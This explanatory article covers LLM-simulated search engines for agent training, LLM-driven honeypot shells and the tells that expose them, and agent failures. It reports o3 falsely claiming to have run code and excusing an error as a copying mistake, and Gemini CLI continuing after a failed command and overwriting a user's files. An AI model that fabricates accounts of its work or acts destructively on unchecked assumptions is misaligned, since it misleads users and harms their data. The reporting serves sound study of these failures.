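Every agent then took the same test with real Google results. The scores below are average percentages of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions, for an agent with 3 billion parameters:

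| What supplied the search results during training | Score on real search |
|---|---|
| nothing (no reinforcement learning) | 8.82 |
| 14-billion-parameter model with a prompt only | 31.50 |
| trained simulator, 3 billion parameters | 30.47 |
| trained simulator, 7 billion parameters | 33.53 |
| trained simulator, 14 billion parameters | 34.47 |
| the same, with noisy results half the time throughout | 32.59 |
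| Google | 32.81 |

An agent trained with the largest simulated search engine scored 1.66 points higher than one trained with Google. Sun and colleagues made six such comparisons, using base and chat versions of three models, and the simulator-trained agent won all six by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The lead disappeared when the share of noisy results stayed at one half, so the advantage in that case seems to come from the order in which the agent sees cleaner and noisier results, which a real search engine can't control. The choice of learning algorithm also changed the simulator-trained agent's score by up to 1.8 points, so I would not read much into the exact size of the lead.

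### Why false search results can teach good searching

An agent can learn as much from ZeroSearch's simulated search engine as from Google, yet the best simulator in AgentWorldBench scored only 37.82 out of 100 for search. Part of the explanation is that the two simulators had different information. ZeroSearch's prompt includes the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to supply the most important fact itself. For example, if the question is which river runs through a small town, a model that has no information about the town can still write a useful document about it when the prompt names the river. AgentWorldBench instead lowers a simulator's score for facts that differ from the real results.

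The agents also learned to decide when to search, choose a query, and ignore results that didn't help. Those skills carry over to real search even if a simulated page gave the wrong population for a town. Sun and colleagues made the agents less likely to learn false facts by leaving the documents out of the loss, so that an agent never practised writing them, and by rewarding answers that matched the true ones.

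This evidence gives no reason to trust a simulated search engine as a source of information, because someone who searches for the river doesn't know the answer and so can't put it in the prompt.

The Qwen Team avoided the problem of false facts by creating 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows, such as a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, so it has to search. The agent also has less reason to mistake the invented facts for real ones.

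The simulator had instructions to "tease information without fully answering" in the short extracts on the results page, so the agent had to open a result to get a full answer. Training with the simulator raised the agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test in which agents collect tables of information from the real web. The same starting model reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so training with the live engine might have caught up later.

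Agents trained in the simulation went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to about 4, while those trained on real search fell to about 1.5. Real extracts often contain the answer, so agents trained on them learn to stop at the extract. The simulated extracts were deliberately unlike real ones, which taught agents to open more pages, a habit that helps when collecting complete tables. A program that shortened real extracts might teach the same habit. If so, the benefit would come from hiding information, which does not require a language model.

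ZeroSearch and Qwen-AgentWorld both come from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Their results on real search are much stronger evidence than scores inside the simulation would be, but Alibaba chose the tests and the competing methods.

### Decoys for intruders

A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders set up to occupy attackers and record their methods. A real machine makes a convincing decoy, but an attacker might use it to reach other machines. A simple program that imitates a server is safer but easier to recognise. A shell simulated by a language model could be both convincing and safe, because the model can print the result of a destructive command without carrying it out.

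Sladić and colleagues built the first such system, shelLM, in 2023. It sent each command to GPT-3.5 along with all the earlier ones. According to *SoK*, a 2025 survey by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 12 security experts tried it and often could not identify the simulated responses. Their judgment is an easier test for the simulator than a real intrusion, though, because an intruder can choose commands that only a working machine can carry out.

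The same group's later system, VelLMes (2025), imitates a database, an email server and a website as well as a Linux shell. Its developers report that in a test with 89 human attackers, about 30% of those given the simulated shell believed it was a real system. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how many people accept a real machine as real, because someone told to look for decoys may become suspicious of any computer.

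Other human tests measured different things, and most were small:

| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's replies to single shell commands | 5 students | 52% of replies convincing |
| GPT-4o's replies to web requests | 10 annotators | 80% of replies convincing |
| SYNAPSE, compared with a fixed decoy | 18 participants | nearly 80% found SYNAPSE more realistic |
| LIMBOSH, compared with a real Ubuntu server | 4 professionals | LIMBOSH seemed realistic |

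These results come from Bridges and colleagues' survey, and none of them measures the share of people fooled over a whole session. The 52% figure is based on more than 1,400 commands and replies, so it is the best evidence on single replies. If each reply had an independent 52% chance of being convincing, only about 2% of six-command sessions would be convincing throughout ($0.52^6 \approx 0.02$). But the students found that long and combined commands were especially hard for the model, so an attacker who typed only simple ones would notice fewer problems.

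Six commands is close to the length of a real attack. Over three weeks on the internet, Guan and colleagues recorded an average of 5.83 commands per attack with their best language model, compared with 2.96 with Cowrie, a widely used conventional decoy. They left out sessions that only scanned for open machines. In a four-week trial, another system, HoneyGPT, recorded six attack techniques that Cowrie had not.

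Longer sessions help a defender, but they are poor evidence that anybody was deceived. Much of the traffic comes from scripts, which do not judge whether a shell is real. A script may stop when a command fails, so a decoy that answers more commands can keep it running longer. Some studies measured sessions in minutes instead of commands, and a slow language model can lengthen those sessions just by making the attacker wait.

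### What gives a simulated shell away

Delay is one of the most common clues that a system is simulated. A real shell lists a small folder almost instantly, while a language model needs time to write the list. A simulation can also be too fast. Degrave's simulated computer found prime numbers faster than his laptop did. In one project in the survey, the decoy was unrealistically slow at some times and unusually fast at others.

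Programs that keep changing the screen are harder to simulate. The command `top` shows a table of running processes and updates it continuously, but a simulated shell may print one table and stop. The text editor `vim` responds to each key press and has no natural point for a model to reply. Even pressing Tab to complete a file name can fail.

The most reliable test relies on a second computer. Suppose an intruder runs a web server and tells the decoy to download a file from it:

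1. The simulated shell prints a progress bar and reports that the download succeeded.
2. The intruder checks the log of the real web server.
3. The log contains no request, so no download took place.

The survey found that attempts to download and use files often exposed decoys. Improving the model's text can't fix this, because the evidence is outside the transcript. Defenders could let the decoy connect to the internet, but that would bring back some of the danger that made them prefer a simulation.

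Designers have dealt with some of the other clues by using the model less. They store answers to common commands, pass simple commands to a conventional program, and shorten the model's input by removing old commands that changed nothing. This reduces delay and cost, though some of the realism then comes from ordinary code, as it did with the imagined desktops.

Nearly all the human tests in the survey used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. *Honeyval* (2026) is a newer framework for testing decoy web servers that run on language models. Better models should give more convincing replies, but they would still need real connections to pass the download test. Bridges and colleagues conclude that decoys are better suited to automated attackers built on language models than to simple scripts or skilled people. Beekeeper, a system that uses a language model to look for flaws in decoys, suggests that such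 attackers may also learn to recognise decoys.

### Programs that never ran

An intruder who thinks a simulated download is real has been deliberately deceived. A chatbot can deceive its user in the same way when it presents imagined output as the result of running a real program.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it any tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports that o3 often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it gave a large number that it said was prime and described a program it claimed to have used to check. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

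A chatbot's answer and its claim about how it got that answer can be wrong independently of each other. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that 17 times 23 is 391 but claim that it ran Python to find the product when it ran no code. Checking the product doesn't reveal the fabrication. To detect it, a user needs the record of which tools the system actually called.

Transluce suggests several possible causes, including training that rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. Another is that the model's earlier reasoning is discarded, which also caused problems in the Hangman experiments. When a user asks how the model got its answer, the reasoning behind it may no longer be in the model's input. The model then has to invent an explanation, and it may say it ran a program because that is a common way to get such an answer.

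Transluce used human and automated testers to look for false claims, and found more from OpenAI's reasoning models than from its GPT models. The search produced many examples, but they don't show how often o3 would fabricate a run in ordinary conversations, where most users aren't trying to provoke this.

### Files that were not where the agent expected

In July 2025, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, to move some files into a new folder on a Windows computer. According to the user's published reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command can instead rename the file to the name intended for the folder. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, and the user lost nearly all of them.

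Unlike o3, Gemini CLI could run commands, and it did. It went wrong by acting on a state that the computer was not in.

| | o3's imagined programs | Gemini CLI's missing folder |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on a real machine | nothing | real commands renamed and overwrote files |
| What was false | the claim that a program had run | the belief that the folder existed |
| What would have revealed it | a record of tool calls | a listing of the directory |

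Giving o3 a Python interpreter might have prevented its false claims about Python, but Gemini CLI already had access to the real filesystem and needed to check that the folder existed before moving anything into it. Like other published sessions, one user's report of lost files doesn't show how common the failure is.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured a related kind of error. The Qwen Team examined an agent's reasoning during real terminal tasks and picked out the turns in which it predicted what a command would do. These predictions matched the real result 69.9% of the time before the agent was trained as a simulator and 78.3% of the time afterwards, so more than a fifth were still wrong.

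This is not a rate of fabricated execution, because the agent made each prediction before acting and then saw the real output, so it could correct itself. To measure fabrication, researchers would have to collect ordinary conversations, find every claim that a program ran, and compare each claim with the record of tool calls. To measure wrong beliefs, they would also have to count the cases in which the agent acted again without noticing that the output contradicted its prediction.

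An agent can read an error message and still misunderstand the system that produced it. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, an agent had to set up a mailing list using Postfix, a mail server, which kept rejecting a message because the recipient wasn't on its list of known recipients. Before the extra training, the agent assumed that Postfix chooses a route for a message before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check comes first, added the address to the list, and completed the task.
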